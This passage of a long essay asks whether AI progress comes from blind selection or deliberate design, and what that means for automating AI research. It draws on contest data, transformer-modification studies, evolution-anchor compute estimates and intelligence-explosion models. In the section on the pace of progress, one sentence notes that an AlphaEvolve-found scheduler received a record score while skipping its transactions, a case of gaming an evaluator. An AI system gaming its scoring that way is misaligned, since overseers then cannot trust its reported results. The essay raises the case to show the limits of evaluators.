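Miu and colleagues divided the entries into "tweaks", which modify the leading program, and "leaps", which differ greatly from it. Tweaks were two to three times as common as leaps overall, but 16 times as common among entries that took the lead, so a tweak was about five to eight times as likely as a leap to take the lead. But leaps that took the lead improved the score about 11 times as much, on average, as tweaks that did. Multiplying the number of successes of each kind by their average gain attributes roughly 60% of the total improvement to tweaks and 40% to leaps, though the gains varied so much that this split is only approximate.

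Most contestants borrowed directly from only two or three entries, but those entries had borrowed from others. The average entry contained code from 49 original sources, and successful entries combined the work of about 19 contestants. No contestant had to know where all the parts came from or, presumably, why each one worked. But copying also reduced the variety of programs, as contestants concentrated on refining the leader.

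This looks like evolution by variation and selection, but the data don't show how contestants came up with their changes. A one-line tweak could be a random change to a number or the result of an hour's analysis. Contestants could also test ideas privately, so the 6% success rate leaves out some of their failures. *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2020) found that most progress came from people who switched flexibly between copying and innovating, which suggests that the contestants' judgement mattered.

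### Family trees of AI models

AI developers also publish work for others to modify. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on 1.86 million models from Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models. They arranged the models in family trees, with an original model at the root of each tree and modified versions as its descendants. They treated the descriptions and labels that developers publish with each model as its traits.

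Related models resembled each other, as heredity requires, but two models with the same parent tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent. Independent random mutation would produce the opposite pattern. If each copy changed one trait in ten at random, a child would share about 90% of its parent's traits, but two siblings would share only about 81%, because each changed separately. The siblings must therefore have changed in the same direction. For example, models that handled many languages often had descendants listed as English-only.

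The trees are good evidence of directed variation, but the direction may not be towards better models. Many developers use the same tools, which fill in parts of a model's description automatically, and this alone would make siblings look alike. The traits also don't include a measure of quality, so they are not enough to calculate the terms of Price's equation.

### Transformer changes that did not carry over

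Researchers have proposed many changes to the transformer, usually with experiments in which the change helped, but most widely used models contain few of them. To find out why, Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, put more than 40 of the changes into the same code and trained models of about 220 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) with the same settings. Only about five changes gave a meaningful improvement. Most of the useful ones were minor or came from people who had worked with that same code.

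A change might fail only because it needs different training settings. To check this for one design, Narang and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings, and 23 still did worse than the ordinary transformer. More likely, many reported gains depended on details of the original experiment, much as Thompson's circuit depended on its chip.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes and models of 1.2 billion parameters. They trained each model on the same text, with the same settings and amount of computing, then averaged its accuracy on 12 standard tests. To measure how much accuracy varied by chance, they trained the unchanged model three times from different random starts. Its accuracy averaged 48.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points.

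Six changes appeared to help, six appeared to hurt, and seven made no clear difference. But with 19 comparisons, there is a 62% chance that at least one useless change will pass the usual test of statistical significance. After Zhao and colleagues corrected for this, only two improvements remained. The larger improved performance by 0.9 points, while the worst change lowered it by 16. Training with one of the two improvements then failed in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters.

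The main result may be a little too pessimistic. Seven changes that had outscored the unchanged model at the smaller size also completed training at 3 billion parameters, and all seven outscored it again, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Several of the small gains are therefore probably real, although all seven comparisons relied on a single run of the unchanged model. The ranking shifted considerably, and the best change at the smaller size came sixth at the larger one. Some of the failed changes might also work with other settings or in much bigger models, where their inventors reported success.

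How much a change seemed to matter also depended on the score used. The change that lowered accuracy by 16 points, replacing one standard operation with a simpler function called a sigmoid, raised the model's prediction error by only 2.4%, so a researcher who looked only at prediction error would have thought it nearly harmless.

These results show that researchers often can't predict which changes will help outside their own experiments, but not that the changes were blind. Neither study tested random changes to the transformer, many of which would presumably stop it from working. The ideas they tested had already succeeded somewhere, so the studies don't measure how many others researchers tried and dropped.

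### A change without a theory and a rule with one

Gated layers, the change that Shazeer attributed to "divine benevolence", were among those that did carry over. In an ordinary transformer, one part of each layer multiplies its input *x* by a table of numbers *W*₁, applies a simple function σ to each result, and multiplies by another table, *W*₃. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) adds a third table, *W*₂, so that the output becomes

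*z* = (σ(*xW*₁) ⊗ *xW*₂)*W*₃,

where ⊗ means multiplying matching entries. Each entry of σ(*xW*₁) works like a gate that strengthens or weakens the corresponding entry of *xW*₂. Shazeer made the tables narrower so that the total number of parameters stayed the same, then tried several functions for σ and compared the results.

SwiGLU became the most widely used version in language models, according to *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024). Six years after Shazeer's experiments, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the reasons for its success as poorly understood and proposes an explanation. Developers adopted SwiGLU because it scored well, as selection requires, and researchers looked for a theory afterwards.

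However, Shazeer tried a short list of plausible versions of something known to be useful, so his variation was not blind. Researchers had used gates in neural networks since the 1990s, and a 2017 design had already combined them in this way. Chance may have partly determined which version won, since Zhao and colleagues found no measurable difference between SwiGLU and its close relative GeGLU.

By contrast, Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues started from theory in 2022 to solve a practical problem, choosing the learning rate for a large model. The learning rate sets how far each training step changes the model's parameters. The best value usually depends on the model's width (the number of artificial neurons in a layer), and testing many values on a very large model costs too much.

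Their argument, in simplified form, starts with a neuron in a layer of width *n*, which adds up *n* inputs, each multiplied by a parameter. With Adam, a standard training method, one step changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the size of the error. These changes tend to push the sum in the same direction, so they move it by an amount proportional to *n*η. In a layer 16 times wider, the same learning rate would move the sum about 16 times as far and could make training unstable. Dividing η by 16 returns the change in the sum to about its original size.

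The full theory gives similar rules for the other parts of the network. Yang and colleagues found good settings for a model with 40 million parameters and used the rules to transfer them to one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results of a GPT-3 model of the same size, and finding the settings took 7% as much computing as training the large model once.

Here people used theory to work out what to change, and by how much, before they tested it. But the theory did not give them the best learning rate for the small model, which they found by trying many values. It let them do this trial and error on the small model, where each test took less compute.

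### A few innovations that depend on scale

Even a reliable improvement may contribute little to overall progress. Researchers often measure an improvement by how much less computing a new method needs to reach the same performance. An earlier study estimated that new methods reduced the computing needed for language models by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this reduction to particular innovations, but their experiments with small models and estimates from other papers accounted for a factor of less than 100.

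Most of the rest appears to come from innovations whose benefit grows with scale. Suppose two methods perform equally well at some starting budget, but each further level of performance takes 10 times as much computing as the last with the new method and 12.6 times as much with the old one. The new method saves only about 20% of the computing after one level, but after ten it is 10 times as efficient. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes this as a change in the exponent of a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's performance to the computing used to train it.

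Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two such innovations could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. The other was "Chinchilla" scaling. In 2022 a DeepMind team trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to the results, which implied that developers were building models too large for the amount of text they used. The team then trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of its predecessor, on more than four times as much text, and it performed better with about the same amount of computing.

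The estimate depends on extrapolating from much smaller experiments and on the choice of baseline, because a method can look far better than an LSTM but no better than last year's transformer. If the estimate is roughly right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady series of discoveries came from running a few of them on bigger computers.

That seems to favour design over the gradual accumulation of small changes, but, as in the contests, a single innovation can consist largely of older parts. The transformer's inventors deliberately removed word-by-word processing so that computers could handle a whole passage at once. They also reused attention, a way of relating words to each other that others had developed for LSTMs, and the connections that He and his colleagues had introduced for image networks.

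*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another reason why the important innovations work best at large scale: researchers were looking for methods to use with growing amounts of computing. In evolutionary terms, the growth in computing changed the environment, and selection favoured the methods that did well in it. Researchers limited to small computers might have kept different methods.

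### Does stating a hypothesis help?

Experimenters can remove at least some of the reasoning steps from a language-model agent and repeat the work, which they cannot do with human researchers. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, built an agent that followed the scientific method. In each round it wrote down a hypothesis, predicted a score, changed its program, ran a test and compared the result with the prediction. When it got stuck, another agent proposed a different way of looking at the problem.

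The task was to write a program that finds the short DNA patterns to which particular proteins bind. On data for 132 proteins, the agent's program scored 0.842 and STREME, a standard tool, scored 0.803. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Smith then removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Each version had ten runs, all with the same language model (GLM-4.7), starting program and 15 test cases. As a control, separate agents each wrote one program without seeing earlier attempts.

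| Version of the agent | Average best score after 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Full scientific method | 0.794 |
| No predictions | 0.843 |
| No comparison of predictions with results | 0.854 |
| None of the scientific method | 0.846 |
| Minimal prompt with the problem and the last attempt | 0.890 |
| Best of 15 independent programs (expected) | 0.846 |

The full method did worse than independent attempts and used more than seven times as many tokens. The agent also predicted its scores poorly. Depending on the version, between 32% and 61% of scores fell inside the range it had predicted. Most wrong predictions were too optimistic, and they did not improve with practice. Detailed feedback on individual cases was more useful. In a version without the scientific method, replacing this feedback with a single score lowered the average best result by 0.038.

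The experiment found no sign that making predictions helped. With ten runs per version, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.06 or more, so it can't show that making predictions did harm either. The minimal prompt beat the full method by more than 0.06, but its lead disappeared on a separate test with 53 proteins, where its best program scored 0.874, compared with 0.877 for the full method and 0.876 for the independent attempts.

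Smith also ran three evolutionary systems, OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve, whose programs scored between 0.852 and 0.862 on the separate test. A modified version of CodeEvolve produced the best program, at 0.882, but two repeats reached only 0.805 and 0.702. Smith concludes that the designers of AlphaEvolve and similar systems were right to rely on populations and external selection. The data support only the weaker conclusion that all the approaches reached about the same level. The evolutionary systems did not clearly do better, even though some of their runs tested more than 1,000 programs, compared with 15 attempts per run in the main experiment.

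The study covers one task and one language model, which had probably learned about existing programs for finding DNA patterns. It also tested a written procedure rather than the agent's understanding. An agent may have a good reason for its next edit even when it doesn't have to state a hypothesis, or it may fill in a form and not use what it wrote.

### Selection, design or both

The sliders with random payoffs are the clearest case of improvement by selection alone, since there was nothing to understand. No AI example is as clear, but the spread of SwiGLU comes close, because developers kept it for its scores and still don't agree on why it works. The many transformer changes that worked only in their original setting also fit selection, which favours whatever scores well under the test conditions.

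The learning-rate rule fits design much better because its inventors derived the change before they tried it. Design also explains why sibling models on Hugging Face change in the same direction, if their developers were adapting them for similar uses. The DeepMind team's formula is a mixed case because it came from hundreds of trials and did not explain why the pattern held, but it let the team predict a better model before building it.

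High failure rates are consistent with both blind search and deliberate design, because capable designers also fail most of the time when they work at the limit of what they understand. Recombination doesn't distinguish the two either, since evolution can combine old parts by chance and an engineer can do so on purpose. Comparing researchers' choices with random ones would be a more direct test. A study like that of Zhao and colleagues could include this comparison by adding random but workable changes with the same budget.

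## What this implies for the pace and automation of AI progress

Both sides of the debate about how fast AI will advance draw on evolution. The stalling argument starts from the record of evolutionary search, which levels off unless people keep supplying encodings, tasks and evaluators. It holds that AI research is also a search and needs people in the same way, so AI can advance only as fast as people come up with new ideas.

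The takeover argument draws the opposite forecast from the same comparison. Human design is also variation and selection, and it beats blind search because people propose better changes. Language models now generate good changes too, and computers can test them, so machines can take over the work of improving AI and may do it faster than people.

The stalling argument is mostly right about search, but only where variation is random. Tierra's programs stopped gaining complexity and evolved circuits stayed small, but those searches relied on random changes. A language model that edits code does not make changes at random, and neither does a human researcher. Probably nobody has met Yampolskiy's challenge to evolve software from scratch, but a machine that improves AI can start from existing code. Stalled searches therefore support the argument's forecast only if machines cannot supply what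 people now supply.

The takeover argument depends on reliable evaluators, not on Campbell's hard-to-test claim that all knowledge comes from blind variation and selection. Anyone can check AlphaEvolve's matrix method exactly, but the scheduler received a record score even though it skipped its transactions. Much of AI research is deciding which problem to work on and whether a result means anything, and it is much harder to write an evaluator for those decisions.

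### Whether evolution shows that AI is within reach

An older argument uses evolution as evidence that human-level AI is possible. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two forms of this argument. The first is that if a blind process produced human intelligence, the problem can't be extremely hard, so engineers should solve it before long. This assumes that engineers are good at such problems, which evolution is not evidence for. The second form relies on running evolution again on fast computers.

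Both forms assume that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard to evolve. Its existence on Earth doesn't prove this, because anyone who asks how hard it was must live on a planet where intelligence evolved. They would see that evolution had succeeded even if it did so on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, and they disagree about how to correct for it.

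Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the disagreement with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if a fair coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. Under the self-sampling assumption, each person should reason as if they were a random member of some group of observers. They start by thinking heads and tails equally likely. A person who then finds a room number between 1 and 10 should be about 99% sure of heads, because everyone has such a number after heads but only 1% do after tails. Under the self-indication assumption, people also treat their own existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers. They therefore start by thinking tails a hundred times as likely as heads, and finding a low room number brings the odds back to even.

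The self-indication assumption strongly supports the evolutionary argument. If intelligence evolves readily, there should be around 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us, which under this assumption outweighs almost any evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve. A forecast that relies on the assumption therefore hardly uses any facts about evolution. The same assumption would also make people certain that infinitely many observers like them exist, as long as they gave the idea any chance to begin with.

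Under the self-sampling assumption, evolutionary history is evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. Humans and octopuses last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago, a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved good memories and tool use, as did crows and elephants. Observers would find cleverness among their own ancestors however unlikely it was to evolve, but they wouldn't necessarily find it in octopuses. Evolving clever animals from simple nervous systems therefore probably didn't require rare luck. This argument doesn't apply to the origin of nervous systems, which evolved only once, or to the step from clever animals to humans. Octopus brains may also work in a way that evolution could not have extended to human-level intelligence.

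The timing of human evolution also limits how much luck it could have involved. Suppose intelligence needs *n* "hard steps" in a fixed order, each of which would on average take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all the steps happen in time, the chance that they finish within the first fraction *f* of the habitable period is about *f*ⁿ. Earth is roughly 80% of the way through its habitable period. With seven hard steps, only 0.8⁷, or 21%, of such planets would have produced intelligence this early, and with 20 steps about 1% would have. So there could have been a few hard steps, but not hundreds, and probably at most one in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

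Evolution, a search that nobody designed, kept producing more capable brains for hundreds of millions of years, and luck probably doesn't explain all of it. This is moderate evidence against the most general form of the stalling argument, but it doesn't show how much computing such a search would need.

### The cost of repeating evolution

Shulman and Bostrom also estimated the computing power needed to rerun evolution. They assumed 10¹⁹ insects with 10⁵ neurons each and multiplied by ten to allow for other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time. Simulating one neuron for one second takes about 1,000 arithmetic operations in a very simple model and up to 10¹⁰ in a detailed one. To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, the computer would also have to run a billion times faster than real time. They estimated that this would require 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second,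 and Yampolskiy quoted the lower figure. Their inputs seem to give 10³⁴ at the low end, even if a more abstract model needs only one operation per second for each neuron. The fastest computer at the time could perform 10¹⁶ operations per second.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra made a similar calculation, known as the evolution anchor, in a report on when AI might transform the economy. She took the time since the first neurons as about 10¹⁶ seconds. She assumed that the typical animal over that period was about as simple as a nematode worm, whose nervous system performs perhaps 10⁴ operations per second, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at once. Multiplying gives

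10¹⁶ × 10⁴ × 10²¹ = 10⁴¹ operations.

Cotra did not expect AI to need this much computation. She put 80% probability on one of several lower estimates being right, 10% on the evolution anchor, and 10% on something larger, so the anchor served mainly as an upper bound. It mattered because many people relied on the report as a whole. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, cites a 2023 survey in which the report was the second most common source that people deferred to about AI timelines.

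The calculation covers neurons but leaves out the compute needed to simulate an environment. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, argued that this could add many orders of magnitude. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that very long training in fairly simple games might be enough. On Cotra's figures, each worm gets only 10,000 operations per second, so simulating even a simple world could take more compute than simulating the brains in it. An Atari console of the 1970s executed a few hundred thousand instructions per second, so one console per worm would multiply the total by several tens, which is a small change to an estimate this rough. A physically realistic ocean would require far more compute.

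Ahuja and Schmidt had planned to estimate how much computing an environment would require but found it hard to make progress. They instead estimated how much computing the energy Earth receives from the Sun could have supported. Their upper limit was 6 × 10⁴⁰ operations at the efficiency of the human brain and 2 × 10⁴⁰ at that of the whole body, both a little below Cotra's figure. They published this as a draft, and the result depends heavily on how much of the energy is counted. Counting all the sunlight that reaches Earth over a billion years would give roughly 10⁴⁷ operations at the brain's efficiency.

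Other corrections lower the estimate. Much of natural selection acts on traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. An engineer could use smaller populations and select directly for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom thought the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude and saw no good way to choose between these figures. But if intelligence evolved on Earth through rare luck, a reliable rerun would have to simulate many planets, which would raise the estimate.

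Machine learning has already shown how wasteful evolution is. AlphaStar, which learned to play the strategy game StarCraft II at a professional level in 2019, took about 10²³ operations to train. Cotra's figures imply that the animals of the past together performed that many operations every hundredth of a second.

Forecasters now rely much less on such calculations. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes them as one stage in the history of forecasting methods and favours extrapolating AI capabilities directly. It notes that the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010, based on the brain's computing power, and later changed this to 2040. Cotra now works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and uses its "time horizons" in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). These measure a task's difficulty by how long it would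 take a human expert. Her January forecasts for software engineering looked much too conservative within weeks.

The anchor is still useful, but only as a rough estimate of how much compute it might take to reach human-level AI with almost no help from human understanding. That much compute is far out of reach, so the stalling argument is right that blind search won't produce such AI soon, but AI companies are not using blind search.

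### Who designs the learning algorithm

Some researchers want to automate far more of the design without using as many resources as natural evolution did. In *AI-GAs* (2019), the computer scientist Jeff Clune proposed "AI-generating algorithms" as an alternative to what he called the manual approach, in which people discover the parts of an intelligent system one by one and hope that somebody will eventually fit them together. An AI-generating algorithm would search for the neural network's layout and the learning algorithm, and generate the tasks on which the system learns. Clune expected this to work because learned solutions had repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones. There is also a precedent in biological evolution, which Millhouse and colleagues describe as the only design process that has led to general intelligence.

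The results for Clune's three parts are mixed. In network layout, random choice did about as well as leading search methods once people had prepared the options. AutoML-Zero rediscovered basic learning algorithms, but only small ones. POET generated increasingly hard obstacle courses, but no other kind of environment. Stanley described the same limit at the workshop that Millhouse and colleagues report, where he discussed evolving mazes together with programs that solved them. A maze could reproduce if some program solved it, and only a limited number of programs could reproduce by solving the same maze, so the programs could not all settle on the easiest one. Mazes and programs both became more varied and complex, but Stanley conceded that the environments were still only mazes.

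People often cite Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) in support of the same conclusion. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), argued that researchers keep trying to build their own knowledge into AI, and that general methods of search and learning overtake these efforts as computing gets cheaper. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. They show that people don't need to tell a machine how to play Go, but not that it can work out how to learn without them, because people invented the methods that won. Human designers shifted their work from the subject matter to the learning algorithm.

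Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, expects human programmers to keep doing most of the design work in building AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). He rejects the picture in which an outer search does most of that work, as evolution did for the brain, and produces a learning algorithm that its owners don't understand. He prefers a comparison in which programmers take the place of evolution: the genome corresponds to the code they write, a lifetime of learning to a training run, and an adult's mind to the trained model.

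Byrnes's main reason is that automated design suits programs that are complicated but quick to run. An image classifier needs a great deal of detail about what trucks look like, and a computer can run it thousands of times a second. Learning algorithms, by contrast, work by fairly simple principles, and testing one properly can take weeks on a supercomputer. If each test takes a month and ends in a pass or a fail, ten years of tests on one machine provide at most 120 bits of information, which is very little for designing anything from scratch. Byrnes thinks programmers would look at each result and work out what to change, instead of waiting for the search to do it.

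He also argues that a search inside a giant neural network would produce a very slow algorithm. To sort a list, for example, the network would have to imitate sorting with multiplications, whereas a programmer would use the chip's instructions.

Byrnes concedes that the evolutionary picture might fit one case, in which ordinary training produces a model that already knows a great deal and can keep extending its knowledge without further training. He thought GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had part of this ability but could not extend its knowledge without limit.

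Byrnes makes a good case against blind search for learning algorithms, but his case against automating the work is much weaker. People can read the code a language model edits, and it uses the chip's instructions like any other program. An agent can also read the results of a test and form a theory about what went wrong, which is what Byrnes expects programmers to do. It can run small tests first, as the inventors of the learning-rate rule did. If AI progress depends on ordinary engineering, automating it depends on whether machines become good engineers.

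Other writers expect AI to take a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump like the one in human abilities, which grew slowly for millions of years and then rose sharply within a few thousand. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that the human jump had a cause that AI lacks, because it happened when culture began to preserve what individuals learned. A brain that makes two small adjustments per second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. For most of history, nearly everything an animal had learned was lost when it died. Once culture preserved even one part in 10,000 of it, human knowledge could grow about 100,000 times as fast as genes could change.

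Pope sees no comparable waste in AI development. Companies put most of a computing budget into training one large model instead of millions of small ones that they then delete. His figures are very rough because they treat every adjustment as equally informative, but the argument depends only on the difference being large. The argument removes one reason to expect a sudden jump, but it doesn't show that progress will be slow. Pope thinks progress could speed up sharply around the time AI systems contribute more to AI research than people do.

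### What AI agents do in AI research

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop on automated AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports that some observers expected full automation and rapid acceleration, while others saw AI tools as a mundane extension of existing software.

Measurements of how much AI helps human programmers are consistent with both views. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In a later study, returning developers took 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones 4% less, but the uncertainty range for each group included no effect. METR thinks the true benefit could be much higher, because the study tended to miss the developers and tasks that gained the most.

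The AI company Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa argues in a July 2026 note for METR that this increase plausibly makes individual researchers a little over twice as productive, so the gain in research may be much smaller than the gain in code.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard in the least time, shows improvements to training methods more directly. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, 82 successive improvements made training 33 times faster, an average of 4.4% each. Agents had contributed little by then. METR estimated that each 1% took about 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. If this rate held throughout, the whole improvement took around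 5,600 hours, or roughly three years of one person's work.

The contest looks like a favourable case for the takeover argument, because the score is exact and even people fail most of the time. Agents still contributed little, which suggests that the quality of their proposals also limited them, at least on code that people had already improved dozens of times.

Elsewhere, progress has been fastest where computers can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures of AI capability around the time reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in 2024. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. If so, AI will take over the easily scored parts of research first, and people will spend more of their time on the rest.

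### Whether automation would speed itself up

AI systems could take over AI research without causing runaway progress, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose that each doubling of the total research done so far multiplies the quality of AI software by 2ʳ, and that AI systems do all the research at a speed proportional to that quality. Each doubling of the research total then takes 2¹⁻ʳ times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last and the growth rate keeps rising, but if *r* is 0.8, each takes 15% more time and the growth rate falls.

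Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a model of this kind. It compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown, and concludes that software probably improves fast enough to sustain the acceleration. AI systems might then become dramatically better within months on the same computers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 METR note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, also treats the strength of this feedback as the central question.

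The estimate of *r* comes from a period when computing power and the number of researchers both grew. If Gundlach and colleagues are roughly right, most of the measured gains in efficiency came from a few innovations that help only at larger scale. With a fixed amount of computing power, the same research effort might have produced much less, and the true value of *r* for software alone would be lower. Forethought also lists fixed computing power as a major obstacle, which limits how many experiments a million automated researchers could run, however good their ideas were. This limit is a better reason to expect slow progress than the stalling of evolutionary search, and it applies whether or not the ideas come from people.

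AI progress could also become far faster than people have managed alone while still depending on them. If agents did half of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go twice as fast. It would go 10 times as fast if agents did 90% of the work, and 100 times as fast if they did 99%, provided computing kept up. Kwa's simple forecasting model, which METR published in February 2026, predicts 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032.
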